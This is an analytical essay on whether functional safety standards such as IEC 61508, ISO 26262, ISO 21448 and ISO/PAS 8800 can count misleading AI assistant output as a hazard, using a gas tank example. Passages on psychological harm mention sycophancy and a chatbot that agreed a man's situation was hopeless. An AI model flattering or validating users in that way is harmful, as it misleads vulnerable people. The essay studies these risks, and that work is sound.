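# Can Functional Safety Standards Cover Misleading AI Output?

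## How functional safety works and what it would take to cover misleading AI output

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control and protection systems whose failure can injure people. Examples include the interlock that stops a machine's blade when someone lifts the cover, railway signals, and a car's anti-lock brakes. Engineers in the field work to international standards, the most general of which is IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and many industries have derived their own versions from it. The standard sets out how to find the dangers in a piece of equipment and how reliable the protection against each one must be.

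AI assistants can cause a different kind of failure in the same workplaces. Suppose a technician is putting a gas separator tank back into service and asks an AI assistant for the tank's pressure limit. The limit is 10 bar, but the assistant answers 25, which is the limit for a different model of tank, and the technician sets the automatic high-pressure shutdown to 25. The sensor, the controller and the valve all work, and the shutdown will act as set, at a pressure the tank cannot survive. Can standards written for circuits and valves cover an error that reaches the tank only through what a person believes?

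### How engineers protect a tank

In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a heat sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Better insulation on the windings protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

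In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) analyzes a tank much like the technician's. The analysis starts with the thing that needs protection, here the tank, which the standard calls the equipment under control. An ordinary control system keeps the tank running from minute to minute. The analysts leave out the safety systems at first because they want to know how dangerous the tank is without them.

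The next step is the hazard analysis, often done as a HAZOP (hazard and operability study). In this workshop, people who know the plant combine properties such as pressure, level and flow with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "none". For each combination, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. For "more pressure", they find that an outlet valve could close by mistake, causing gas to build up and leading to an explosion. Lundteigen assumes that the valve closes by mistake once a year.

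If the owner will tolerate an overpressure accident only once in 1,000 years, the protection has to cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. Lundteigen's example uses two systems to do this. An electronic shutdown measures the pressure and closes the inlet valve, and it may fail one time in 100. A mechanical relief valve may fail one time in 10. If the two fail independently, the accident happens 1 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 times a year. The shutdown is a safety function, meaning a function intended to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a particular hazardous event. The relief valve has the same purpose, but it contains no electronics, so IEC 61508 does not govern its design.

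The engineers next turn the failure probability they need into a safety integrity level, or SIL. There are four. For functions in "low demand", which a plant needs no more than about once a year, the measure is the average probability that the function fails when the plant needs it:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | from 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |
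| 3 | from 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 2 | from 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | from 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |

One failure in 100 is on the border between two levels, and Lundteigen picks the stricter one, SIL 2. The scale stops at 0.00001 because that is roughly the best that complex electronics can achieve, according to the definitions part of the current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). A SIL also sets how much care must go into the hardware, software and working procedures because, according to Lundteigen, the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure.

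Once the level is set, the engineers specify what the function must do. In an example from IEC's guide, a machine has a rotating blade under a cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and this function must meet SIL 2. Verification then checks the result of each design stage against that stage's specification, and a final validation tests the finished installation. Once the plant is running, staff record failures, recalculate the failure probability, and test the equipment more often if the probability has moved outside the range for the required SIL.

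Once the technician has set the shutdown to 25 bar, it no longer reduces the risk by a factor of 100, and only the relief valve still protects the tank. On Lundteigen's figures, an accident would then be expected once in 10 years instead of once in 1,000. The routine recalculation would not reveal this, because every component fails as often as before. Lundteigen says a change of setpoint needs a formal review, going back to the hazard analysis if necessary. The review will catch the error if the reviewers consult the tank's design documents, but not if the technician skips it or the reviewers ask the same assistant.

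### The chain from hazard to harm

Most safety standards take their basic vocabulary from *Safety aspects* (2014), known to engineers as Guide 51, which IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for people who draft standards. It defines harm as injury or damage, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. For the tank, the gas under pressure is the hazard, the technician standing beside it creates the hazardous situation, the rupture is the hazardous event and the injury is the harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chain to decide which commands a household robot should refuse. A hot surface is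 a hazard even in an empty room, but the hazardous situation begins only when a person comes within reach of it.

Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and what chance they have to avoid or limit the harm.

It is not obvious where the assistant's wrong figure belongs in this chain. The gas is dangerous whatever anyone believes about it, and the figure only makes the rupture more likely. Medical device makers have faced the same question. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, an article from a consultancy in that field, reports that the risk management standard ISO 14971 gives incorrect information as an example of a hazard, and that this confuses people because a wrong display is a link in a chain of causes and injures nobody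 directly. Many companies have therefore adopted their own narrower definitions of "hazard". The definition determines whether analysts start from the wrong information and ask what it could lead to, or start from the gas and may never consider the assistant.

### Four standards and two ways of rating risk

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety-related systems in any industry. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles and addresses hazards caused by random hardware faults and by systematic faults, such as design errors. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise in vehicles when nothing has failed, either because the function is inadequate for the situation or because a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the safety of AI elements in road vehicles. All four standards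 concern safety as opposed to security. In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, from security, which concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. An assistant that misleads a technician with no attacker involved is a safety matter.

Car engineers rate risk differently from plant engineers. Under ISO 26262 they judge each hazardous event on three scales:

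| Rating | What the engineers judge | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | how badly the event could hurt people | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | how probable the driving situation is in normal or foreseeable use | E0, incredible | E4, high probability |
| Controllability | whether the driver or others at risk can react in time to avoid harm | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable |

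A fixed table then converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The top class on all three scales gives ASIL D, and lowering any one of them by a single class gives ASIL C. Most low-risk combinations get no ASIL and are labeled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary development practice is enough. An event in severity class S0 is always QM, as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. Engineers never have to compute a probability explicitly, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) stresses this difference from its own quantitative method. The ASIL is therefore coarser than a calculated failure rate, but perhaps easier to use where nobody has good data.

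A design gets a better controllability rating if people can notice trouble and react. A driver misled by the car may notice nothing, so misleading output can add a danger and also remove the human correction that the rating relies on.

### Misleading output as a hazard

Functional safety can apply to an advisory system, which informs or recommends and leaves the action to a person. IEC's 2004 guide lists "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety" among its examples of safety-related systems, and it counts the critical actions of a human operator as part of a safety-related system. The guide is older than the current edition of the standard, but the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes a similar position in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), which covers certain decision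 support systems, including tools for clinical decisions and for handling critical alarms.

Whether a tool has a safety function depends on whether anyone relies on it to keep a risk at an accepted level. A plant that issues an assistant to its staff for looking up pressure limits arguably relies on it in this way. A general chatbot on the technician's own phone has no safety function, because nobody gave it one. The standard would not accept the AI as a protection in either case. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI, because the specification of a trained system is hidden in its training data and engineers cannot review its workings as they review ordinary code. Even when AI is kept out of the safety function, the IET advises that engineers must still consider how AI elsewhere in a system affects safety, for instance by feeding a bad reading to a protective device or by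 triggering the device more often.

Misleading output is AI output, such as a wrong pressure limit, that gives the user a false or incomplete picture they may act on. It is an informational hazard when considered as a potential source of harm through the user's actions.

An epistemic hazard is a use of AI that lowers people's ability to notice, check or judge, and it can exist even when every output is correct. If the assistant has given the right limit every time for two years, the technician may have stopped reading the plate on the tank, and a colleague who joined last year may never have learned what limit would be plausible for such a tank. No accident has happened, but the plant has lost a check, so people are less likely to catch the first wrong answer.

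Both differ from the "information hazard" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2011, which is harm from spreading true information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The remedy for that hazard is to withhold information from people who might misuse it, whereas more information would have kept the technician safe.

### Five conditions

For a functional safety standard to handle misleading output as it handles an outlet valve that closes by mistake, five conditions have to hold:

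1. The resulting harm is of a kind the standard counts.
2. The output counts as a cause.
3. Analysts can write down the path to harm in advance.
4. They can estimate its risk.
5. They can specify a measure against it and verify that the measure works.

The tank explosion clearly counts as harm because it injures people. The standards differ in what else they count, and under Guide 51 drafters may cover only people, or property and the environment as well. A technician who has forgotten how to judge a pressure limit has not been injured, so the epistemic hazard is hard to count as harm unless someone can link it to a later accident.

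Whether the output counts as a cause depends on the standard's wording. A wrong answer could qualify if the standard requires only a potential source of harm. It is less likely to qualify if the standard requires a malfunction, because an assistant that produces a fluent wrong number may be working as designed.

The path can be written down for the technician's case. The assistant gives a wrong limit, the technician enters it, the outlet valve closes, the relief valve fails and the tank bursts. HAZOP was designed for pipes and fluids, but Lundteigen notes that it also suits data flows and work sequences, and a workshop could ask what happens if an answer is "other than" the right one. The IET suggests adding failure types specific to AI, such as inaccurate predictions and a shift between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A general assistant is harder to cover because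 the same technician may ask it about a solvent or a bolt torque an hour later, and no workshop can list every question.

Estimating the risk requires figures for how often staff ask about safety limits, how often the answer is wrong, and how often they act on a wrong answer without anyone stepping in. No handbook of component failures contains these figures, but functional safety may still be workable without them. IEC concedes in the 2010 edition that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and lets developers claim that a safety function meets its target if they have met all the requirements. This approach depends on requirements that people have reason to trust. In 2024, the IET found no generally agreed body of knowledge on what would be enough for AI.

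A verifiable measure would have to be as specific as the blade specification, with its limits of 5 mm and one second. "The assistant shall not mislead" is too vague to verify. A rule that the shutdown controller must reject any setpoint above 10 bar is specific enough, and engineers can test it without knowing anything about the AI. The IET expects many systems to need a rule-based protective layer of this sort. It works for the tank because somebody knows the right limit and can build it in, which will not be true of most questions people ask an assistant. An easier measure is a notice that answers may be wrong. Guide 51 ranks information for users last, after safe design and protective devices, and forbids using it as a substitute for either, because users may not follow it.

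## What the four standards count as harm

Any safety standard would count an injury to a technician as harm. IEC 61508 also includes damage to property in its definition, so a burst gas tank counts as harm even if nobody is nearby. ISO 26262 covers only harm to people, so a car that rolls into an empty parked car has done no harm under that standard.

### The definitions side by side

The wording goes back to Guide 51. IADC's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, prints the guide's 1999 and 2014 definitions together. Both cover injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment, but the 2014 version changes "physical injury" to "injury".

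IEC 61508 uses the 1999 definition and cites the guide as its source. ISO 26262 uses nearly the same words for people but leaves out property and the environment. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) quotes the ISO 26262 definition from the first edition. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard's terms, gives the same wording for the second edition.

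| Standard | Edition | What counts as harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | second, 2010 | "physical injury or damage to the health of people"; also damage to property or the environment | IEC, citing Guide 51 of 1999 |
| ISO 26262 | second, 2018 | "physical injury or damage to the health of persons" | *ISO 26262 용어*; matches Guide 51 of 1999 without property and the environment |
| ISO 21448 | first, 2022 | probably the same as ISO 26262 | inferred from its role as a companion to ISO 26262 |
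| ISO/PAS 8800 | first, 2024 | probably the same as ISO 26262 | inferred from its role as a companion to ISO 26262 |

The last two rows are inferences, but fairly safe ones. A car maker applies all three vehicle standards to the same car, so it would make little sense for "harm" to mean different things in each. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also fits this reading, since it concerns the risk from undesired behavior "at the vehicle level". The wording could still change, because a successor is at an early stage. Its first part, ISO's *Road Vehicles*, will define the vocabulary for a series on AI safety in vehicles. ISO listed it as a newly registered project in October 2026.

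Leaving property out of the definition of harm changes what analysts look for. Bagschik and colleagues analyzed an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a highway to shield them from crashes. Because ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to persons, their list of what the vehicle could harm includes only people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and not, for example, a guardrail the vehicle might scrape.

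Property is secondary even under IEC 61508. According to the draft scope of the third edition, IEC is "mainly concerned" with systems whose failure could affect the safety of persons or the environment. Under the draft, people can also use the standard for a system that protects "equipment or product" when its failure could have serious economic consequences. A glass maker could therefore apply it to a control that keeps a furnace from ruining a batch, even if a failure would hurt nobody.

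### The word "physical"

If harm has to be physical, much of what a misleading answer can do to a person might fall outside the standards. The English text of ISO/IEC Guide 51 dropped "physical" from its definition of harm in 2014, but it is unclear whether the drafters meant to widen the definition. The foreword doesn't list this among the eight main changes from the 1999 edition, and the French text of the same edition still has *blessure physique*, "physical injury". ISO/IEC confirmed the guide without changes in July 2025, so no new wording is coming for now.

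Some medical device specialists consider the change substantive. The 2019 edition of their risk management standard, ISO 14971, uses the shorter definition, and the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) calls the change "subtle, but very important" because it removes a limit on what counts as harm.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably drop "physical" too. The 2025 draft of its definitions refers to the 2014 guide, whereas the 2010 edition referred to the 1999 one. But a committee can update a reference without changing the definition, and the draft's list of significant changes doesn't mention harm. ISO 26262 kept "physical" in 2018, four years after the guide had dropped it. The 2013 entry for *harm* in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, also has the 1999 wording.

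The new edition is close. IEC registered the final text of the definitions part in June 2026. Voting on the general requirements closed on November 13, according to the project's IEC record, which still listed that part as in development. The 2010 wording applies until the new definitions come out. ISO 26262 may change later, since ISO has marked its vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), for revision.

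### Five outcomes of a wrong answer

Bad AI output could lead to any of these five outcomes. A driver asks an assistant whether she can open the radiator cap, it says yes, and the coolant burns her hands. A man dies by suicide after months of conversations in which a chatbot agreed that his situation was hopeless. A worker loses his pension because an assistant gave him the wrong deadline for a form. Police arrest the wrong woman because an AI system identified her as the suspect. Someone gets a false belief from a chatbot but never acts on it.

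| Outcome | IEC 61508 | The three vehicle standards |
|---|---|---|
| Burn | harm | harm |
| Suicide | harm | harm |
| Lost pension | probably not harm | not harm |
| Wrongful arrest | not harm, apart from any injury or illness it leads to | not harm, apart from any injury or illness it leads to |
| False belief nobody acts on | not harm | not harm |

The table covers only the outcomes, not whether the AI's answer would count as their cause under a standard. The vehicle standards apply only to vehicles in any case.

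The burn is an ordinary injury. The suicide also counts, because death is the most severe damage to health and none of the quoted definitions depends on who inflicted it. The harm can take months to develop, since a note to IEC's definition of a hazard includes dangers with a long-term effect on health, such as the release of a toxic substance, as well as sudden ones such as fire and explosion. A developer could not dismiss the case by pointing out that the man was already depressed, at least under the approach in ISO/IEC Guide 51. It calls for an analysis that identifies vulnerable consumers among the likely users, including people whose mental condition puts them at greater risk.

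But if his worsening depression in the months before he died doesn't count as harm, analysts have no harm to record until it is too late to help him.

The worker's lost pension is a financial loss. In an engineering standard, "damage to property" most naturally means that something is broken, although a lawyer might call a pension property. *Definitions and Terminology*, a book chapter on the vocabulary of safety engineering, measures such damage by what it costs to replace the object. The economic clause in the third-edition draft doesn't cover the loss either, because a pension is neither equipment nor a product.

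The arrested woman has lost her liberty, which is neither an injury nor damage to her health, so her weeks in a cell do not count as harm under the four standards. If an officer breaks her wrist, that counts, and a lasting anxiety disorder might too. Under ISO 26262, the arrest and the lost pension would both fall into severity class S0, so neither could lead to an ASIL. Some AI standards outside functional safety do count the loss of rights as harm.

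### Psychological injury as damage to health

The standards may already cover psychological injury. Their definitions of harm to people have two parts, injury and damage to health, and in English "physical" might apply to both or only to the first. The French text of Guide 51, *blessure physique ou atteinte à la santé*, is clearer because *physique* follows the word for injury and describes only that word. On this reading, damage to health need not be physical, and both ordinary and medical usage treat a depressive illness as a matter of health.

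If this reading is right, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 already cover mental illness, and dropping "physical" would mainly affect mental injuries that fall short of an illness, such as a bad fright.

In practice, analysts think mostly of bodily harm. ISO 14971 has had the wider wording since 2019, but Johner Institute says the harms under it are usually impairments of body structure, such as a cut, or of body function, such as the ability to see. The wider wording evidently hasn't made psychological injury a standard entry in medical device analyses.

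Engineers built the standards' severity scales for bodily injury. The ISO 26262 scale has no obvious place for a year of depression that leads to someone losing their job. *Definitions and Terminology* measures harm in deaths, severe injuries and minor injuries, plus replacement and clean-up costs. An illness without a severity class has no risk rating, and the method needs that rating to set a SIL or an ASIL.

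Methods for finding hazards have a similar bias. Bagschik and colleagues treat the kinetic energy of the vehicle and of other traffic as the dangerous element. Analysts can then work out who might be hit and how hard, but a conversation has no quantity equivalent to kinetic energy.

Evidence of psychological harm is also harder to get. Guide 51 tells drafters to gather accident data and injury records. Hospital records are likely to list a coolant burn together with its cause. Depression has many causes, and some chatbot users would have become depressed anyway, so incident reports can't show how many cases the chatbot caused. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

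These are serious measurement problems, but they don't show that depression falls outside "damage to the health of people". Doctors already grade depression with standard questionnaires, and a committee could map those grades onto severity classes. Until one does, I expect many teams to accept psychological injury as harm in principle but leave it out of the ratings.

 

Some researchers think safety practice is already taking a wider view of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for the most capable AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The paper describes hazards in safety assurance as those that could cause "physical, environmental or increasingly some psychological harm", and links this wider view to the arrival of AI in safety-critical settings. One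 of its examples is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, which it says could cause certain psychological harms. It also notes that some safety cases for AI exclude such harms by design. For example, one proposal counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

This is modest evidence of a change, because the remark about psychological harm is a single sentence that rests on one earlier paper, which Habli co-wrote. When Feakins and colleagues define a safety-critical system, they mention loss of life, property damage and environmental damage, but not psychological harm. The paper shows how some safety researchers now use the word "hazard", but not that a committee has written that use into a standard. Its authors ask who should decide which hazards a safety case has to include.

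### Whether a false belief is itself a harm

Suppose the technician believes the tank's limit is 25 bar, but a colleague reads the plate and sets the shutdown to 10 bar. The tank is safe and nobody is hurt. Has the assistant harmed the technician?

A false belief is arguably a harm in itself. The technician asked for a fact because he needed it, and he is worse off with a false one even if nothing goes wrong. Counting the belief as the harm would also be practical, because the analysis could stop there. Nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general assistant's answers, but testers can measure how often the assistant leaves people believing something false.

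Where to stop in a chain of events is partly a matter of choice. Johner Institute notes that a medical device often leads to a chain of harms, each causing the next, and that each one meets the definition of harm in ISO 14971. But every harm in such a chain is already an injury or damage to health. A belief about a pressure limit is neither, so it comes before the first harm.

Counting the technician's belief as harm would also distort the risk calculation, which includes people's chance of avoiding the harm. The colleague who reads the plate prevents an explosion, so a plant that requires this second check should have a lower calculated risk. If the belief were the harm, it would already have happened when the colleague arrived, and the check would barely lower the calculated risk.

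Severity would be just as awkward to rate. A wrong pressure limit and a wrong football score are equally false. To rank one above the other, analysts would have to consider what people might do with each, which means they would still be rating the later injury.

So a false belief fits the four standards better as a step towards harm than as harm itself. Analysts still need to consider beliefs that nobody acts on. If an assistant wrongly convinces a woman that she has an incurable disease, the belief may cause harm by making her ill with anxiety, even if she does nothing.

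ISO/IEC warns drafters that a lack of past incidents "does not necessarily imply a low risk". The plant should therefore record the technician's wrong figure as a near miss, because the colleague may not be there the next time he asks.

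## What the four standards count as a cause of hazard

An injury counts as harm under all four standards, but none of them covers every injury. Each deals only with injuries that come about in certain ways. Consider three errors that AI could make in a car:

- A camera model, which is software trained to recognize objects in images, misses a pedestrian in the car's path.
- A driver asks the car's assistant about a red warning light. The light means that the brakes are losing fluid, but the assistant says the car is due for a service.
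- The assistant summarizes a recall notice. Every sentence of the summary is true, but it leaves out the instruction not to drive the car until a dealer has repaired it.

Any of the three could lead to a crash. Whether engineers must treat them as causes of a hazard depends on which standard they follow and, for the assistant, on what the carmaker relies on it to do.

### Failures and malfunctions

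Like Guide 51, IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", with no condition on its cause. The limits come from the standard's scope, which in the draft third edition covers systems "used to carry out safety functions" and leaves out dangers from the equipment itself, such as electric shock.

This scope allows for many ways a safety function can fail. The technician's setting of 25 bar defeats the tank's shutdown whether the wrong number came from a typing error, a misprinted manual or an AI assistant.

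ISO 26262 is narrower. It counts a source of harm as a hazard only if it is "caused by malfunctioning behavior of the item", according to the definition quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). The item is the system under analysis, for example the brakes and their control unit. Malfunctioning behavior means a "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". This includes broken parts and programming mistakes, which make the car do something its designers did not intend, but excludes harm from behavior they did intend.

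Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this approach assumes a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. In one of their examples, the intended behavior was itself unsafe. A manufacturer had programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and the cars did so until a safety recall in the United States.

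They also describe a series of collisions, some fatal, in which cars with driving automation ran into stopped or crossing vehicles. The manufacturer says the design intent is for the driver to avoid such situations. If the design intent includes a driver who never stops paying attention, the car has not malfunctioned. A carmaker could likewise defend an assistant by stating that drivers should check every answer against the manual.

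Bagschik and colleagues encountered this limit when they analyzed their unmanned vehicle for road works. They wanted to include situations in which nothing malfunctions but the vehicle is in conditions its designers did not plan for, such as unsuitable weather or a road of the wrong width. They therefore counted operating in such conditions as a failure in itself.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO wrote ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), for hazards of this kind. Its introduction explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", and that some systems can behave dangerously even without faults. ISO 21448 therefore replaces "malfunctioning behavior" in the definition of a hazard with "hazardous behavior at the vehicle level".

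The hazardous behavior comes from one of two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers told the system to do. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. Neither causes harm until there is a triggering condition, a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of the system's dangerous reaction.

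Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car, with nothing broken, driving behind a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can only partly observe the load of a vehicle ahead, so the car keeps too short a distance. The sensors' limited view is a performance insufficiency, triggered by the ice on the roof. When a sheet of ice falls, the car carries out the evasive maneuver its designers specified, which is inadequate. The poor maneuver is an insufficiency of specification, triggered by the falling ice.

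The stop-sign software also fits this definition. An instruction to roll through stop signs is an insufficient specification, however faithfully the car follows it.

ISO 21448 also goes further than ISO 26262 in counting what people believe as a cause of hazard. Its list of causes includes poorly designed user interfaces that lead to confusion, overload or inattention. One example is mode confusion, in which the driver thinks a function is on when it is off. ISO writes that this "can directly lead to a hazard", so it already accepts that a car can endanger people by letting the driver form a false belief. The published list also has a separate entry for functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, which was missing from the list in ISO's 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

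Another addition is reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the draft, ISO divided it into direct misuse, which can itself trigger hazardous behavior, and indirect misuse, which prevents the driver from controlling that behavior. Opening a door that then blocks a sensor's view is direct misuse. Indirect misuse includes not watching the road, because the driver may then be unable to step in when the automation makes a mistake. ISO excludes what it calls feature abuse, such as attaching a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks whether the driver is holding it.

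Counting foreseeable misuse as a cause of hazard weakens the defense that drivers should have checked the manual. A notice telling them to do so may turn reliance on the assistant into misuse, but that misuse is foreseeable, because a carmaker that puts an assistant in a car can expect drivers to ask it about warning lights and believe the answers.

However, ISO 21448 may not apply to the assistant. It covers functions that need situational awareness to be safe and that get this awareness from "complex sensors and processing algorithms". A camera model fits this description, but an assistant that answers from the owner's manual does not.

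The words "at the vehicle level" also make it harder to cover misleading AI output. The 2021 draft referred to hazardous behavior "of the system", which would easily cover a wrong answer. Under the published wording, engineers have to decide whether a spoken sentence counts as vehicle behavior. It may well count, since carmakers already treat wrong information on displays and camera screens as hazards.

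The standard doesn't settle whether the assistant's answer is "hazardous behavior", because neither it nor ISO 26262 defines the term, as Putze and colleagues point out. Readers can't infer the meaning from the definitions of "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" either, since all three depend on it. Putze and colleagues propose returning to Guide 51's definition of a hazard and defining hazardous behavior as behavior of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. The assistant's answer would qualify under that definition. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, which gives it a chance to fix the wording.

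### Output insufficiencies

ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behavior that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". Any of these could cause the driver to hear the same wrong sentence about the warning light. The cause is a systematic error if a programmer swapped two lines in a table of meanings, a random hardware error if a memory chip failed, and an output insufficiency if a language model composed the sentence while all its software and hardware worked.

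The term "output insufficiency" is older than ISO/PAS 8800. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) takes it from ISO 21448 and applies it to missed objects, detections of objects that are not there, and wrong predictions of where something will move. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the idea to AI that does not perceive the surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. This unit falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

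*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) relies on the same distinction for AI that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. The battery system has no complex sensors, so the paper uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. The in-car assistant is closer to the battery system than to the camera.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not tell engineers how to find hazards, however. They must do that under another standard and bring the results along as safety requirements. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the process for a camera model that detects stop signs:

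1. An analysis under ISO 26262 sets how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
3. They work out how far from the sign the car must begin to brake, and in how many camera frames the model must detect the sign before then.
4. They write the requirement for the model. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 meters.

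Another requirement limits the error in the sign's position to 1.2 meters. False detections are also restricted, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. A single missed frame does not violate the requirement. The model's output is insufficient only if it fails to meet a target that engineers derived from the danger to the whole car.

Deriving such a target can be difficult even for driving. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for taking the targets as given when the older standards do not supply them for cars that drive themselves with a driver on standby. An assistant's answers affect the car's movement less directly than a stop-sign detection does, so deriving a target for them would probably be even harder.

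### What counts as a malfunction in a language model

Calling an output a malfunction requires knowing what the output should have been. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) quotes ISO/PAS 8800's definition of an AI model, which produces an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The definition excludes software that only follows rules its programmers wrote, so engineers cannot check an AI model line by line against such rules.

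Engineers can still often check the results, for example by confirming whether a stop sign is present. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* describes trials of an MD-11 airliner in which a neural network translated the pilot's ordinary steering commands into changes of engine thrust meant to have the same effect. Engineers can compare the aircraft's movement with what the pilot asked for. The paper states that it does not cover language models, whose output often has no comparable reference to check against.

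Applying ISO 26262 to a language model therefore requires deciding what its "design intent" is. If the intent is what training rewarded, such as plausible text or text that human raters like, a fluent wrong answer is not a malfunction. Only garbled or missing text would clearly count. If the intent is to give drivers correct information, every wrong answer is unintended behavior and could be a malfunction.

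The broader reading is closer to what drivers expect from an assistant, but it includes errors that the usual measures cannot remove. Engineers can correct a programming mistake or add a backup chip, but neither helps if the model gives a wrong answer even though all its parts are working. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it keeps them in a separate standard because they need different measures.

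In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) try to extend the idea of insufficiency to AI in general. They consider ISO 26262's definition of a hazard unsuitable for AI and start instead from the "intended functionality" of ISO 21448. A single wrong category violates the intended functionality of a classification system, while the violation in a tool that screens job applicants may be a pattern, such as gender discrimination. They use "AI hazard" for the underlying reason a system cannot do what its developers intended, such as biased training data. Developers can look for such reasons long before anyone is hurt, but they still have to write down the intended functionality, which differs between applications.

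The notion of insufficiency solves the part of the problem that concerns blame. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker could argue that the assistant broke no rule, because nobody had written one about recall notices. Under ISO 21448's definitions, the missing rule is itself the insufficiency, and it counts if it contributes to hazardous behavior.

Prevention depends on the specification. Before the car goes on sale, somebody has to think of requiring the summary to include the instruction not to drive, a requirement that is obvious after a crash. ISO 21448 offers limited help. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), it has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification. Koopman and Widen add that ISO expects engineers to find gaps by repeated testing, and presumes that the specification can become complete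 enough before release.

How realistic this is depends on the range of questions an assistant will take. Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty people attribute to AI in automated driving comes from the open world the cars operate in, and would affect any technology. The same is true of assistants. A car has a limited number of warning lights, and the carmaker knows what each one means, so the carmaker can write down the correct answers and test the assistant against them. It could even have the assistant read the manual's entry aloud word for word. But nobody can list in advance everything that drivers will need to know from every document.

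### When an advisory system is in scope

IEC 61508 applies to an advisory system only if the system has a safety function. In the gas tank example, the plant might replace the automatic shutdown with an assistant that monitors the pressure and tells an operator when to act. The safety function might then be to close the inlet valve within two minutes of the pressure passing 9 bar. This function also depends on a pressure sensor to supply the reading, an operator to follow the advice, and a valve that closes.

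IEC allows this arrangement. According to a note in the third-edition draft, "a person can form part of a safety-related system", but the standard does not consider the related human factors requirements in detail. Engineers may therefore count the operator as part of the protection, but they will find little in the standard about how to word the advice, how much time the operator needs to check it, or how several false alarms affect the operator's trust.

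This omission matters because the operator may well be the weakest part. Suppose the assistant fails to give the right advice once in 100 times, and the operator fails to follow right advice once in 20. If the sensor and valve always work, and the operator never makes up for the assistant's failures, the function succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. It fails about 6 times in 100, which is in the SIL 1 range. Even a perfect assistant would only reduce this to 5 in 100, so improving the AI alone could not bring the function up to SIL 2.

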